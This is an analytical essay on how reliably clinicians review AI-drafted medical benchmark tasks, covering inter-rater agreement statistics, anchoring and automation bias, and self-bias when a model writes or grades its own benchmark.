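HealthBench's rubrics are often specific to one country's health system. In one conversation about chest pain, a criterion requires the response to give Brazil's emergency numbers, but the number in Japan is 119. JHealthBench-L adapts 79 of these conversations, with 1,022 criteria.

GPT-5.5 translated each rubric and then drafted a version adapted to Japan, citing Japanese sources. For every criterion in a case, one specialist decided whether to keep the plain translation, adopt the model's draft, rewrite the text or delete it. Two other physicians then reviewed the result independently, without knowing whether a criterion was a translation, a model's draft or a specialist's rewrite. They could pass each criterion or ask for a minor or major fix. Finally, a group of the paper's authors, centred on its physicians, resolved every flagged criterion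 in a "meta-review".

This blind review stops reviewers from favoring criteria written by specialists over those written by a model. The blinding is probably imperfect, since a reference to a foreign institution suggests that a criterion is an unedited translation. The eight reviewers included the five specialists who had prepared the cases. None reviewed their own cases, but a panel from outside the project might have been stricter.

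Both reviewers passed 955 of the 1,020 criteria that they both assessed, or 93.6%. The other 65 had at least one flag.

| Origin of the text | Criteria | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain translation | 149 | 21 | 14.1% |
| Model's draft, adopted by the specialist | 825 | 41 | 5.0% |
| Specialist's rewrite | 45 | 3 | 6.7% |

The last criterion, which a physician had added, had no flags.

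These figures don't show that the model writes better criteria than specialists do. With only 45 rewrites, the underlying rate for specialists could be anywhere from about 2% to 18%. The difference between translations and drafts is too large to be due to chance, but the specialists had chosen which text to keep in each case, so the 5.0% is the rate for drafts a specialist had already approved. Unfiltered drafts would presumably do worse.

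### Why 93.7% agreement gives a kappa near zero

The two reviewers agreed on 93.7% of the criteria, which sounds as if another pair would reach much the same decisions. But two reviewers who each pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they flag criteria at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

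Hisada and colleagues report that kappa was near zero. This is because the two reviewers rarely flagged the same criterion. They raised 68 flags in all, and 65 criteria had at least one, so at most three criteria can have flags from both reviewers. The true number is probably one, because 93.7% agreement corresponds to 956 criteria, one more than the 955 that both reviewers passed. The remaining flags would then be on a few criteria that didn't have two complete reviews. If the two reviewers flagged equally often, the counts are as follows.

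| | Second reviewer passes | Second reviewer flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer passes | 955 | 32 | 987 |
| First reviewer flags | 32 | 1 | 33 |
| Total | 987 | 33 | 1,020 |

Each reviewer passes 987 of 1,020 criteria, or 96.8%. By chance, both would pass 0.968 × 0.968 = 93.6% of them and both would flag 0.1%, so chance agreement is 93.7%. Observed agreement is also 93.7%, so kappa is zero. Three shared flags instead of one would raise kappa only to about 0.06.

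Hisada and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the "prevalence paradox", in which kappa can be low despite high raw agreement because one answer is far more common than the other. They conclude that the 93.7% confirms the quality of the specialists' work and, correctly, that it doesn't measure how reliable the reviewers are. But kappa is near zero because the reviewers flagged different criteria. Two people flagging 33 criteria each at random would share about one, which is how many these reviewers shared. If the reviewers had each flagged 33 criteria and 17 had been the same, raw agreement would have risen only to 96.9%, but kappa would have been 0.50, so the high pass rate doesn't force kappa to zero.

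### Subjective flags or missed defects

One explanation is that the flags were mostly matters of preference. For example, one reviewer might want to split a long criterion in two, while another might leave it as it is. Another explanation is that the rubrics contained many real defects and each reviewer found only a few.

Many of the flags probably reflected one physician's preference. Capture-recapture estimates the total number of defects, including unfound ones, from the overlap between two reviewers' lists. With 33 flags each and one in common, the estimate is 33 × 33 ÷ 1 = 1,089 defects, which is more than the number of criteria. Three shared flags would still imply about 385. That is more than a third of the criteria, which is hard to believe after a specialist had gone through them. The meta-review also overruled some flags. One reviewer wanted to delete a criterion that gave points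 for containing no factually incorrect information, arguing that nobody could judge it reliably, but the authors kept it.

Other flags identified mistakes. One criterion took away eight points for telling the user to follow the emergency dispatcher's instructions and stay on the line, which is good advice and should have earned points. Hisada and colleagues trace about a third of the flagged items, more than 20, to faults like this in the original HealthBench rubrics, including duplicates and contradictions. At most three criteria were flagged by both reviewers. Even if some of these faults were debatable, most of them must have been passed by one of the two reviewers, as well as by the specialist before them.

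A case about postnatal depression shows how this can happen. Its rubric contradicted itself in two places. It gave points for suggesting that the patient split or skip a dose of her antidepressant, but took points away for changing the dosing without consulting her psychiatrist. It also rewarded advice to have more caffeine in one criterion and penalised it in another. One reviewer corrected the criterion about dosing, and the other corrected one about caffeine. The tally records these as two disagreements, although neither correction was a matter of taste.

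Both explanations are therefore partly true, and the published logs could help separate them. The sentence about factually incorrect information appears in eight of the 79 cases, so readers can check whether other reviewers objected to the same words. A researcher could also sort the flags into clear errors and preferences, then calculate the overlap for clear errors alone.

In either case, a new pair of reviewers would probably flag a similar number of criteria but mostly different ones. This difference may have little effect on how models rank. When Hisada and colleagues compared 18 models on the localized benchmark and on the plain translation, the rankings were similar (Kendall's tau 0.817), although the criteria differed far more than two panels' versions would. Verdicts on individual criteria were less stable. The same response got a different verdict 17.7% of the time on criteria whose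 text had changed, compared with 7.3% where the text was identical and only the grading was repeated.

PhysicianBench would be more sensitive than JHealthBench-L to a change of panel. A JHealthBench-L case has about 13 criteria, so changing one moves the score a little. To pass a PhysicianBench task, an agent has to pass every checkpoint, so one change can turn a pass into a fail. If a second panel altered 6% of the 670 checkpoints and the changes were spread randomly, about a third of the tasks would contain at least one altered checkpoint.

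### The same physicians as graders

During the same sessions, the reviewers also judged whether an AI response to each conversation met each criterion. On the 911 criteria worded identically for both physicians, they agreed 75.6% of the time. Kappa was 0.51, even though raw agreement was much lower than in the review. The responses met about half the criteria, so chance agreement was only about 50%, which gives a kappa of (0.756 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.51.

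Hisada and colleagues call this agreement substantial, though a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 is usually called "moderate". The choice of physician could still matter a lot. The two physicians' scores for the same response differed by an average of 0.235, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

The 0.51 can't replace the missing evidence on review, because grading and reviewing are different kinds of work. A grader answers a specific question about each criterion, while a reviewer has to notice that something is wrong, and a criterion passes if they don't. The physicians could therefore grade fairly consistently and still find different defects when they review.

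Borgohain and Mariathas found that which physician did the grading explained only 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench's grades, while 81.8% remained specific to the individual case. A project could adjust scores to correct for some physicians being stricter than others, but this would not correct disagreement that varies from case to case. A new panel could give similar average scores while disagreeing with the first about many individual answers.

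### What one reviewer per task leaves unknown

PhysicianBench's clinicians seem to have divided the tasks among themselves, so no two of them separately judged the same draft. Liu and colleagues report no measure of agreement between clinicians, and this design couldn't have produced one. On the project's website, they describe each task as "written or reviewed by a practicing physician", which is a claim about one physician's judgement.

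Liu and colleagues list the test environments, the agent software and the grading software for release, but they don't mention the review logs. With the logs and the original drafts, another hospital could repeat the review and compare the results edit by edit.

### Calibration and partial double review

In PatientAgentBench, eight clinicians scored 75 conversations between AI agents and simulated patients on a five-point scale. Two to four of them scored each conversation on each aspect of quality. They couldn't see the names of the agents' models or the scores already given by the language models that normally do the grading.

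Before this, the clinicians practiced on other conversations in three rounds. They scored too generously at first, then too strictly. Vatanparvar and colleagues responded with written guides and examples, and only two major disagreements remained in the last round.

Calibration makes a panel more consistent, but it also makes the panel's agreement a poorer predictor of what untrained clinicians would do. A second panel would need the same guides to get the same results. The researchers also compared the clinicians' practice scores with the language models' scores after each round. If that feedback moved the clinicians' scores closer to the models' scores, some of their later agreement with the models came from the training.

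The clinicians' scores were within one point of each other 63–93% of the time, depending on the aspect of quality. Agreement was lowest, at 63%, for how helpful the agent was, and it was 70% for how well the agent judged urgency. These figures are not corrected for chance. Two people choosing scores from 1 to 5 at random would be within one point 52% of the time, so 63% is weak agreement. The figures also cover only the clinicians' scores for conversations, and no comparable figure exists for their approval of the scenarios.

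Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring agreement on a benchmark's answers in *CliniCARE-Bench*. In this benchmark, AI agents audit hospital records, for example to determine whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The possible answers are yes, no, not enough data and medically ambiguous. Two clinicians checked the rules for each of the 25 types of question. Three AI systems then answered all 750 cases, and the majority answer became the reference.

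Clinicians checked samples of these answers. On 75 cases with one clinician each, the reference matched the clinician's verdict in 64 of the 70 cases where the AI systems had reached a majority (kappa 0.87). Another 25 cases had two clinicians each, who agreed with each other on 80% (kappa 0.69). Readers need this second result to judge the first, because it measures how often clinicians agree among themselves. With only 25 cases, though, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 61% to 91%.

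The clinicians read the three AI systems' reports in random order under the names Alpha, Beta and Gamma, so they couldn't favour a particular company's model. But they relied on the evidence in those reports and didn't search the patient's record themselves, and Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that the review is "not truly independent". Two clinicians could agree because the same laboratory result was missing from all three reports.

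The clinicians also rated whether each report was sound. They rated most as sound, so Chatrath and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, a statistic that estimates chance agreement in a way that one very common answer doesn't inflate. It was about 0.70. AC1 is a reasonable choice, but it can be high even when reviewers rarely flag the same tasks, whereas kappa would be low. On the JHealthBench-L counts above, AC1 is 0.93, although the reviewers shared only one flag. Benchmark developers should therefore publish the four counts in the table as well as any coefficient, so readers can see how many flags the reviewers had in common.

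### A minimum design for a repeatable review

Two clinicians should each review the same randomly chosen drafts before either has asked for changes. Thirty of PhysicianBench's 100 tasks would provide about 200 checkpoints to compare. At least some pairs should include a specialist in the relevant field.

Neither clinician should see the other's comments or know who or what wrote each passage. If the project trains its reviewers first, it should use tasks from outside the sample and publish the training material.

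Released logs should contain the original drafts, every verdict and comment, each edit with the decision on it, and the ruling on any dispute. The project would have to check the logs for private information before releasing them, since a reviewer's comment may quote the patient's record.

The project should report the exact versions of the drafting model and the revising agent, along with their instructions. It should also include saved copies of any sources they retrieved, because a later web search may not find them.

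This design would let others repeat the review, but it would only partly predict what building the tasks again from scratch would produce. A small trial could test that directly by having two panels each turn the same ten consultations into finished tasks, using the same drafting model but without seeing each other's work. The researchers would then run the same agents on both sets and count how often an agent passed one panel's version of a task and failed the other's. They would need to run each agent several times on each version, because GPT-5.5's results on PhysicianBench varied even when the tasks stayed the same.

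## Whether seeing a machine's draft changes a clinician's judgement

Clinicians may also agree with one another simply because they have all read the same draft. In PhysicianBench, the reviewer sees the model's version of the task before forming a view of it. If the draft sways the reviewer, approval is weaker evidence that the task is right.

Psychologists distinguish two ways a machine's draft could change a clinician's judgement. Anchoring is the tendency for a later judgement to stay too close to a first suggestion, whether from a person or a machine. It can happen even when someone thinks hard about the suggestion. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without enough scrutiny, even when it is wrong.

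Suppose the draft of the hydrocortisone task gives the patient 40 mg a day, and an internist working alone would have chosen 20 mg. If she considers the draft carefully and settles on 30 mg, she has anchored on it. If she approves 40 mg without checking because the draft looks competent, she has shown automation bias. Telling her to check more carefully should help with automation bias, but it may do little about anchoring, which happened even though she considered the draft carefully. Most experiments can't separate the two biases, because they record only the final answer and both biases move it towards the machine's.

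### The argument that approval overstates agreement

The worry about AI-drafted tasks rests on three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who see a plausible suggestion move towards it.
2. Clinicians do the same when the suggestion concerns medicine.
3. Reviewing a drafted task is similar enough for this to happen there too.
4. Clinicians therefore approve more of a draft than they would have written independently.

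For example, if ten endocrinologists each wrote the hydrocortisone task, perhaps five would require an immediate cardiology referral. If all ten reviewed a draft that already required it, perhaps eight would approve. Those eight genuine approvals would make an even split look like a consensus.

The conclusion is consistent with the draft being right. The draft may remind a reviewer of something she would have forgotten, in which case moving her judgement towards it improves the task.

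### How suggestions changed people's labels

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested the first premise with 410 online workers, who made more than 7,000 annotations. The workers read short quotes from community conversations, such as New Yorkers discussing COVID-19 vaccines, and chose the themes that applied to each. Five people labelled each quote. A control group saw no suggestions. Other groups saw GPT-4's labels as a list of "suggested tags", as the same list marked as coming from AI, or as answers already highlighted on the form. Another group saw suggestions from Llama 3.1, an open model.

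The suggestions saved no time. On the New York quotes, the control group averaged 54 seconds per quote. The groups that saw suggestions averaged 66 to 91 seconds, but they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. The suggestions did change the labels a great deal.

| Workers who had to choose a label for it to count | GPT-4's labels that counted when workers saw no suggestions | GPT-4's labels that counted when workers saw them |
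|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Schroeder and colleagues then used the workers' majority labels as an answer key for the models. They scored each model by F1, which combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it found, and has a maximum of 1. The same GPT-4 answers averaged 0.47 against the control group's key and 0.79 against the key from workers who had seen GPT-4's list. On one theme, health education and support, the score rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

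Majority voting makes the effect look larger than it was for each person. If every worker had the same independent chance of choosing each suggested label, raising that chance from 45% to 70% would raise the share of labels chosen by a majority from about 40% to about 84%. This is only a rough guide, because some labels are more obvious than others. PhysicianBench seems to have one reviewer per task, so the change in a single person's judgement matters more there.

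These results may not apply to clinicians, because the participants were crowdworkers interpreting ambiguous quotes. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers may be easier to influence than experts. The control group's labels also can't be treated as correct answers, because unassisted workers often disagreed, and some suggestions may have drawn attention to themes those workers had overlooked.

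Medical tasks contain both factual and interpretive questions. A reviewer can look up a patient's sodium level, but has to judge how soon the patient should see a cardiologist. The annotation results therefore apply more naturally to interpretive questions.

### Clinicians who received wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an early and widely cited experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced readers it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so experience reduced the effect but didn't remove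 it. Sánchez notes that the error rate was far higher than in real systems and that no patient depended on the answers.

In a later trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from the language model GPT-4o if they wished. The advice was unaltered for half of the physicians. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

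Physicians offered unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% range 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that viewing the advice was optional and that about 70% of physicians in each group did so.

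The trial shows that wrong advice leads to worse answers than right advice, but this doesn't quite show that wrong advice does harm. The group with flawed advice also went without good advice on three cases, so it could have done worse even if every physician had ignored the errors. The trial's registered aim, in *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry), was to measure the extent of automation bias, but separating that bias from the effect of the missing help would have required a third group working without AI. The trial also can't show whether the 20 hours of training reduced the problem, since every physician had taken it.

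In a smaller study in Sánchez's review, ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations both with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The test set contained unusually many AI errors, and there were only ten readers. But the finding is troubling for task review because it suggests that an AI can lead readers to miss something just by leaving it out. A reviewer could likewise overlook the need for extra hydrocortisone during a fever if the drafted solution omits it.

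The closest published parallel to reviewing a drafted task is a study of replies to patient messages. According to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which the physicians could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained factual mistakes or potentially harmful omissions.

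According to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), physicians sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unchanged, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal adequately with the errors. Three quarters of them nevertheless considered the drafts safe. Nobody wrote replies from scratch for comparison, so some physicians might have made the same omissions without a draft. The low detection rate still matters for a benchmark, because undetected errors end up in the task.

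### Evidence that clinicians resist

Other studies found clinicians much harder to sway. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs with an AI that was right about 79% of the time. They named the correct condition first about 33% of the time with the AI and 11.5% without it. When the AI was wrong, its advice made almost no difference to their accuracy. Columbia DBMI's report on the version published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, describes expertise as a "firewall".

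The firewall may be weaker than this suggests. Physicians who are right only 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. If a physician replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, her score stays the same even though the AI changed her judgement. Counting how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong answer would measure its influence better than their accuracy does.

The best evidence from ordinary practice is a trial with 111 specialists and 2,069 patients in China, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). A chatbot interviewed patients and wrote a report, including a preliminary diagnosis, which the specialist read just before the consultation. A classifier did little better than chance (F1 0.57) at telling these specialists' notes from notes written without a chatbot report. Separate comparisons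 of diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans found no significant differences.

This is good evidence that the specialists didn't copy the chatbot wholesale, but weaker evidence against anchoring in individual cases. The reports and notes agreed on the diagnosis in 66.7% of cases, and clear disagreement was rare because many of the remaining notes were blank. If the chatbot usually suggests what specialists in that hospital would have written anyway, they could adopt its suggestions without making their notes look different as a group. The trial also didn't introduce deliberate errors, so it had no cases in which adopting the chatbot's view would have been plainly wrong.

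The specialists spent about 15 seconds on each report and then talked to the patient, which gave them new information to check the report against, whereas a PhysicianBench reviewer has only the record.

Clinicians can resist advice they should take. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases, half of whom had access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Physicians with access would have done much better if they had moved readily towards the model's answers. However, they had to think of their own questions for the model, whereas a task reviewer starts with a complete answer.

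Clinicians do follow wrong advice in some settings, though how often depends on the setting. The second premise is therefore a valid warning, but it gives no rate that anyone can apply to PhysicianBench.

### How closely task review resembles these studies

Three features of task review should make the draft less persuasive. The clinician is assigned to find faults, whereas the physicians in Biro's study were answering patients. The clinician also has a checklist that directs attention to safety and missing content. Finally, each PhysicianBench case comes with a specialist's earlier answer, an independent standard for judging the draft. This answer helps only if reviewers see it, and PhysicianBench's reviewers may not have.

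The reviewers' expertise, by contrast, should make them rely less on the draft. Xu and colleagues found that medical students relied on the AI more than practising physicians did, and in the mammogram study the least experienced readers lost the most accuracy. But an internist reading a draft about adrenal insufficiency, though far more knowledgeable than a student, knows less than the endocrinologist whose advice the draft is supposed to contain.

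Approving edits differs from the first review because the easiest response to a single proposed change is to agree. But the reviewer is better protected than before in one respect, because she can compare the edit with her own instruction. If she wrote "use 15 mg in the morning and 5 mg in the evening", she decided on the dose before the revising agent proposed anything.

When a clinician's vague comment leaves the choice of dose to the agent, she loses the protection of having formed her own view first. She also won't have formed a view of most companion edits before seeing them, such as the new range for the prescription script in the constructed example.

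A clinician's approval of a draft probably most overstates what she would have concluded independently when the draft omits something, when good doctors disagree about the decision, or when the content is outside her field. Approval is better evidence of her own judgement for facts she can look up and changes she specified herself. Nobody has measured the size of the effect for medical benchmark tasks. Doing so would require some clinicians to write parts of a task without seeing a draft, so that their work could be compared with what other clinicians approve.

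### Judging before seeing the draft

The most direct remedy is for clinicians to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's findings alongside the X-ray, while others recorded their own first and could revise them after seeing the AI's.

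The radiologists who judged first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, so they also lost some of its help. They took no longer overall and rarely changed their first answers. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Judging first may therefore anchor clinicians to their own answers instead of the machine's. A task reviewer who has already decided on two doses a day might reject a draft's three-dose plan even if it is equally good.

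The order made very little difference for findings that were critical or life-threatening to the animal. If clinicians behave the same way, the draft would influence them least on the most dangerous errors.

Xu and colleagues also varied whether physicians made their own diagnosis before or after seeing the AI's answer and a language model's explanation. The share of physicians classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer first. This is thin evidence. The study divided 153 physicians among eight groups of about 19, so 19 points is roughly four people. Its definition of deferential, being right only when the AI was right, also covers any physician who couldn't make these diagnoses alone. By the end of the experiment, accuracy didn't differ between the two orders.

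Some projects have adopted the remedy anyway. In *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026), annotators label sentences before anyone considers a model's labels, and the paper cites Schroeder and colleagues as one reason. The physicians in the MedCalc-Bench audit also answered blind.

Before opening the reference solution and the rubrics, a reviewer could read the instruction and the record, then spend a few minutes listing the actions she considers essential, the acceptable range of doses, and anything that would be unsafe. She would not need to write a whole task, which would defeat the purpose of having a draft. The list would help most with omissions. If it included extra hydrocortisone for fevers, for example, she would easily notice that the draft left it out. The project could also compare the list, as a record of her independent judgement, with what she later approved.

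### Hiding who wrote the text

Blind review, which JHealthBench-L used, probably does little to reduce anchoring. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under either label. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, the groups adopted GPT-4's suggestions at similar rates whether or not the suggestions were marked as coming from AI.

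Both results suggest that the content of a suggestion has more influence than its label. Hiding the source is still worthwhile when a benchmark compares human and machine text, but it doesn't stop the reviewer from seeing the suggested dose of 40 mg.

### Planting known errors

Biro's four faulty messages are a small example of using planted errors to measure how often reviewers catch mistakes. In a benchmark, a specialist could alter a random sample of drafts in ways that resemble real faults:

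- changing a laboratory value so that it no longer matches the record
- deleting the advice about fevers
- narrowing a rubric so that it rejects an acceptable dose
- removing the rule against fludrocortisone

The reviewers would know that some drafts contain planted errors, but not which ones. The project would restore the original text before the tasks went any further.

Detection rates should be reported separately for each kind of error, since a reviewer who notices every wrong value may miss most omissions. The test also needs enough cases to estimate these rates precisely. If reviewers catch 21 of 30 planted errors, the detection rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 83%. Reviewers who know about the test may search harder than usual, which would make the rate too high. The planted errors may also be easier to spot than the mistakes a good model makes, which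 tend to be plausible.

A clinician may miss an error through lack of knowledge, so a detection rate alone doesn't show that the draft influenced anyone. To test for influence, the project could have one group review a draft that omits the advice about fevers while another group lists the essential elements from the record alone. If eight of ten clinicians include the advice in their lists but only three of ten reviewers notice that it is missing, the draft probably distracted reviewers from something they knew. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance, so the comparison would have to cover several omissions.

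### Requiring reasons

Sánchez proposes that doctors in patient care record why they accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation, and that the reason be something other than the fact that the AI made it. His review contains no trial of whether this reduces errors.

PhysicianBench's first review requires reasons only for criticism, which may strengthen the draft's influence on the reviewer. Its approval step requires a reason every time, so agreeing is no easier than objecting, but a tired reviewer can write "consistent with guidelines" about any draft. A more demanding form would ask for evidence that the reviewer could supply only by checking, such as the date and value of the laboratory result that supports a dose.

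The effect of the revising agent's reasons on clinicians' judgement also needs testing. In Xu and colleagues' study, physicians' accuracy rose least when a language model explained the diagnosis and most when they saw only the diagnosis and the AI's confidence in it, although the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The explanations did bring physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy. A benchmark team could hide the agent's reasons for a random half of its edits until the clinician has decided, then compare how many planted bad edits clinicians approve with and without the reasons.

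## Whether the finished tasks favour the model that wrote them

A draft can bias a benchmark towards the model that wrote it even if it doesn't influence the reviewer's judgement. Suppose the drafting model always gives a date for repeat blood tests, and its rubric for the hydrocortisone task therefore requires one. A reviewer would rightly see this as good medicine. But when the same model is evaluated on the task, it meets the requirement because it always gives a date, while an equally careful agent that wrote "repeat the tests if symptoms persist" fails the checkpoint.

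This is self-bias, a benchmark's tendency to favour the model that helped to write or grade it. It can come from any of four parts of a benchmark:

- **The choice of tasks.** A model that invents cases, or helps to select them, may end up with more of the ones it can solve.
- **The wording.** A model may read an instruction or a clinical note more reliably when the text follows its own habits of phrasing.
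- **The reference solution.** If the drafting model holds a mistaken belief about a drug and the reviewer misses it, the same model earns credit for repeating the mistake.
- **The grader.** A language model may give higher marks to answers that resemble its own.

A clinician who reads one task at a time can catch the mistaken belief, but will probably miss the other ways a task can favour the model that wrote it. Each requirement may be sensible on its own, and the advantage shows only when several models take the finished test.

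### Measuring it

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, measured self-bias in machine translation. (This is a different team from the one behind the dermatology study.) They had each model create a benchmark, ran all the models on all the benchmarks, and calculated

self-bias = model's average rank on its own benchmark − its average rank on the other models' benchmarks.

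Rank 1 is best, so a negative number means that the model did better on its own benchmark than on its peers'.

The three models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, all from 2025. Each wrote 200 texts for each language direction, and all three translated every text. The main results are for translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, languages with relatively little text for the models to learn from. To separate the effect of writing the texts from the effect of grading the translations, Xu and colleagues also scored the translations with an independent metric and had the models grade translations of human-written texts.

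| What the model did | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Graded the translations only | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Wrote the texts and graded the translations | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

When a model did both jobs, it came first on its own benchmark. Claude's average rank was 1.123 on its own benchmark, 1.564 on Gemini's and 1.782 on GPT's. Its self-bias was therefore −0.550, which is its rank on its own benchmark minus the mean of the other two (1.673). Claude came last on both of the other benchmarks. When each language was considered separately, the one exception was Gemini on Kurdish, with a self-bias of almost exactly zero.

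Xu and colleagues conclude that bias from writing and bias from grading compound each other. Bias grew for all three models when the writer also graded, but for Gemini and GPT, grading alone produced more bias than writing and grading together. Grading therefore looks like the larger source of bias, although the texts were different, so the results aren't strictly comparable.

The formula can also make a fair benchmark look biased. Suppose models A, B and C are equally good, but A and B always come first on their own benchmarks, while C's benchmark is fair. C's average rank is 2 on its own benchmark and 2.5 on each of the others, so the formula gives C a self-bias of −0.5. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured relative preference, not distance from the truth. The size of each self-bias figure is therefore less informative than the fact that each of the three benchmarks had a different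 winner.

### Why translation may be a special case

Much of the self-bias from writing seems to come from how badly the models write in these languages. Gemini got stuck repeating the same phrase in 22.3% of its Bemba and Aymara texts, and GPT in 5.8%. When Gemini translated its own repetitive texts, it removed the repetition somewhat more often than the other models usually did, which raised its score. Xu and colleagues compared the 50 most varied texts from each model with the 50 most repetitive. The self-bias from writing was smaller on the varied texts for all three models, and for Claude it disappeared.

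Language models don't have this difficulty in English, the language of PhysicianBench. When the models translated English texts into Bemba or Aymara, self-bias ranged from −0.15 to 0.14, with no consistent direction. Xu and colleagues also tested open-ended questions, the kind people ask a chatbot. They describe self-bias in English and Korean as near zero, which is true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT's figure was −0.205 in English, about the same as its −0.218 in Bemba. Fluent English may therefore not remove the problem for every model.

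The study also leaves out the parts of a clinical task that matter most, the reference solution and the rubric. Its graders scored translations against the source text, without a reference translation, so it can't show how much a model gains from writing the reference solution. The models also didn't write a separate rubric for each text. A sentence in Bemba has a limited number of good translations, but a plan for a patient with adrenal insufficiency can include or leave out dozens of reasonable things, and the rubric's author decides which count.

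When the models wrote a reference translation along with each text, the texts became easier to translate. Gemini's error score for Bemba fell from 8.49 to 2.73, though Claude's barely changed. Xu and colleagues infer that a model avoids writing what it can't translate. A model that wrote a patient case and its correct treatment together might likewise avoid cases it couldn't solve.

### Preference or poor judgement

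Critics have questioned the evidence that models favour their own answers when grading. An obvious objection is that a model may prefer its own answer because it is better. Several earlier studies addressed this by using questions with known answers and counting only cases where the model chose its own wrong answer over a right one.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this isn't enough. The model got the remaining questions wrong, so it may be unable to tell which answer is right. If it guesses, it will choose its own answer about half the time even if it has no preference for it. Their control replaces the model's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the model chooses that answer just as often, it is judging badly rather than favouring itself.

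They repeated four earlier studies with this control, using 37,448 comparisons. Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the individual results remained statistically significant. Models differed widely. On a general knowledge test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 62.0% of its vote, 19.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was 0.3 points. When comparing news summaries, GPT-4 preferred other models' inferior work to its own.

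This criticism applies to graders, so it doesn't affect the writing half of the translation study. It also doesn't fully explain the grading half, because guessing would move a model towards the middle of its own ranking, and these models put themselves at the top. Consistent error is a better explanation. A model that misreads a Bemba sentence when translating it will probably misread it the same way when grading, and mark its own mistranslation as correct.

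Preference and a shared mistake both make the ranking wrong, so the distinction matters little to a benchmark's users, but it does affect the remedy. Hiding who wrote an answer might help with preference, but it would not help if the grader makes the same mistake about hydrocortisone as the agent.

### What the drafting model left in JHealthBench-L

The log of JHealthBench-L is the best record of how much of a model's text remains after clinicians review it. GPT-5.5 wrote both the plain translation and the localized drafts, and specialists adopted the model's draft for 831 of 1,030 criteria (80.7%). Of the model's substantive proposals, which replaced a term or reworked the content, 82.4% reached the final benchmark unchanged.

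The model's share of the wording is larger still, because specialists kept its plain translation for most of the other criteria. Hisada and colleagues' published counts imply that 896 of the final 1,022 criteria, or 88%, keep GPT-5.5's exact wording. This isn't by itself a sign of bias, because physicians wrote the original HealthBench criteria and set their points, so most of the content came from people even where the model wrote the Japanese.

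The localized drafts that were kept were longer than the plain translations, by a median factor of 1.15. At least 240 of them grew by 10% or more, and only 51 became shorter. Hisada and colleagues see this as a difference between the model, which tended to add conditions, and the physicians, who did the cutting and reweighting. In the final benchmark, 18 of the original criteria have been removed, 14 have different points, and ten new criteria have been added.

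Their own data weaken this contrast in two ways. The criteria that specialists rewrote were also 1.13 times as long as the translations, so adapting a criterion to Japan may lengthen it whoever does the work. And the model's instructions forbade it to delete, add, merge or split criteria, or to change their points. It could only flag a criterion for human review, which it did in five cases, and in four of those a physician later deleted or revised the criterion. We can't tell from this what the model would have removed if allowed.

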